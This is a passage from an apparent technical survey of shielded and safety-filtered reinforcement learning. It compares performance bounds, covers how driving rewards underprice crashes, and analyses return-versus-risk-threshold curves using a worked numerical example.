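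Another bound uses the probability of triggering the shield instead of the size of the loss. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, study a learner with a backup policy that takes over when a proposed action looks too risky compared with what the backup would do. In training, each takeover is treated as the end of the run, with a penalty of 1, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The learned policy's return is then at most 2P / (1 − γ) + ε below that of any comparison policy. P is the probability that the comparison policy would trigger a takeover, discounted so that later takeovers count less, and ε is the learning error in the training problem. The comparison policy earns the same in training as in reality until its first takeover. After that, it loses at most the penalty plus all later reward, which is worth no more than 1 / (1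 − γ).

If the comparison policy in the example chooses "go" and then takes the edge, it triggers a takeover at the second step, so P = 0.9² = 0.81. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound is 16.2, or 162 points on the original scale, which is looser still. If "go" instead led to s1 in only one run in 1,000 and otherwise ended with a safe reward of 8, this bound would drop to about 0.16 points, while L / (1 − γ) would stay at 10.

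The comparison policy also determines which loss the bound covers. Wagener and colleagues describe their bias as the loss from keeping the agent safe. But if the comparison policy is the best safe policy, the bias measures only how conservative the takeover rule is, and a rule that never interrupts that policy has P = 0. They suggest refining the rule with data from training, which can reduce the loss from conservatism.

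The bound in *Robust Shielding* also uses the best safe policy for comparison, so it covers only the return lost because of the shield. With discounting, the bound has terms for overestimated risks and inexact probabilities, and a third term that comes from the proof. The proof follows the best safe policy for T steps and then switches to one with a margin of safety. The best policy under the shield need not make this switch.

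### When the reward already counts accidents

In the example, the rule "never fall" lowers the optimal return by 0.9, but this loss depends on how the reward treats a fall. If a fall subtracts 20 points, the edge is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, less than the path's 8, so even an unshielded agent learns to take the path. The unshielded and safe optima are then both 7.2, so the safety requirement causes no loss of return, and the exact shield blocks no action that the trained agent would choose.

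If a fall carries a penalty of c points, the return lost to the safety requirement is 0.9 − 0.09c for c up to 10 and 0 for larger c. The return lost to the coarse shield is 1.2 for any c, because that loss concerns the path, which never causes a fall.

Many rewards in use put too low a price on accidents. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed published rewards for self-driving cars and could calculate returns for nine of them. Seven gave a higher return to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked. They also calculated, for each reward, the collision rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same. None of the nine demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashes 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came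 from a racing game, for which real-world standards do not apply.)

The same test applies to the example, where stopping gives a certain 6, while going and taking the edge gives 9 after discounting if it succeeds and 0 after a fall. The two choices have equal expected return if the edge succeeds two times out of three, so under the original reward, stopping is better only when the chance of a fall exceeds one in three. With a 20-point penalty for a fall, that threshold drops to one in nine.

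The shield is still needed after the reward is corrected, because a learner has accidents while it discovers the penalty. Knox and colleagues also discuss the objection that a heavy collision penalty can teach a poor driver never to move. They suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it as the driving improves. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, agents with neither a filter nor a penalty violated the constraints in 82.8% of training steps. The most effective penalty reduced this only to 67.0%, compared with 0.22% for an agent that trained with the filter.

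### Does a shield cost performance?

Jansen and colleagues warn that shielding may restrict exploration and lead to suboptimal policies. Oh and colleagues call it a misconception that hard safety constraints limit what an agent can achieve, and cite four earlier works that hold this view. Alshiekh and colleagues report that their shielded agents performed at least as well as the unshielded ones in every experiment.

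These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they compare different quantities. A shield does not always lower return relative to the unshielded optimum, as the example with a heavily penalized fall shows, but it does whenever every optimal policy needs a blocked action. A sufficiently permissive filter loses no return relative to the safe optimum, as the safety-filtering theorem establishes for a perfect filter. The results of Alshiekh and colleagues concern achieved returns, which also reflect learning error and the penalties that unshielded agents received during training.

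Another position is that return which depends on accepting accidents should not count as lost. This is convincing when the reward leaves out the harm. The agent on the edge earns 0.9 more per run because its reward includes the extra points but no penalty for the fall. Similarly, a car trained on one of the rewards that Knox and colleagues reviewed could lose a lot of measured return under a shield with no loss that its passengers would recognise.

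But this argument does not justify every rule. Suppose the edge ends in a fall only once in a million attempts. The edge is then worth almost 10, and a zero-risk rule gives up 2 points on every visit to s1 to prevent one fall in a million, which amounts to treating a fall as a loss of 2 million points. That may be right for a fatal fall, but for a bruised knee the rule wastes return. Whether the return given up for safety is a real loss depends on whether the people affected would accept the value that the rule places on an accident.

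### Return against threshold

Plotting the best return against the risk threshold displays these values. The risky version of the example, where even the detour and the path can end in a fall, gives the following points when the agent may choose at random:

| Threshold | Best return | Return gained per additional fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | – |
| 0.01 | 7.2 | 120 |
| 0.05 | 7.6 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 8.1 | 10 |

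Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.01 gains 1.2 points per run and causes one more fall in 100 runs, a gain of 120 points per additional fall. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 gains only 10 points per additional fall. An operator who thinks avoiding a fall is worth anywhere between 10 and 120 points should therefore choose 0.01.

The curve of best returns never goes down as the threshold rises, because a looser threshold allows every policy that a stricter one allows. The curve is also concave. An agent that tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between two policies gets the average of their returns at the average of their risks, so the curve cannot lie below the straight line between two of its points. If agents get clearly lower returns at a looser threshold, or if a measured point lies well below the line between its neighbours, the agents have not finished learning or the shield blocks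 too much.

The horizontal axis can show either the threshold the engineer set or the agent's actual risk. With a shield that can only block single actions, the agent earns 7.2 at a threshold of 0.05, which is 0.4 below the curve. It takes the path, so its actual risk is 0.01, and 7.2 is the best possible return at that risk. The shield in effect enforces a stricter threshold than the engineer set. The coarse shield in the original example is worse, since its agent earns 6 at a risk of 0, where 7.2 was possible. For a δ-shield, only the actual risk makes sense on this axis, because δ is not a probability of violation. Heck and colleagues call δ hard to tune.

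Experiments seldom report enough settings to show the shape of the curve. In the lava world of *Easy-to-Use Shielding*, agents under thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 both earned a high reward early in training. This suggests that the curve is flat there and the stricter threshold loses little return, but two points are too few to be sure. Oh and colleagues tried a range of cut-offs for their learned filter and kept the one with the highest return and the fewest violations. The paper gives only the chosen values, so it doesn't show how much return a stricter filter loses.

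Even a complete curve doesn't settle the main decision, because it doesn't show how many points a fall should count against the return. The return may go to the operator while the falls happen to other people. Someone who accepts a risk of 0.01 per run may also refuse the roughly 100 falls it implies over 10,000 runs. The curve also depends on the accuracy of the estimated probabilities. If the true risk on the path is 0.02 and its average reward is still 8, the path gains 60 points per fall instead of 120. An operator who counts a fall as a loss of 100 points should then stop in s0, although the path looks better on the original curve.
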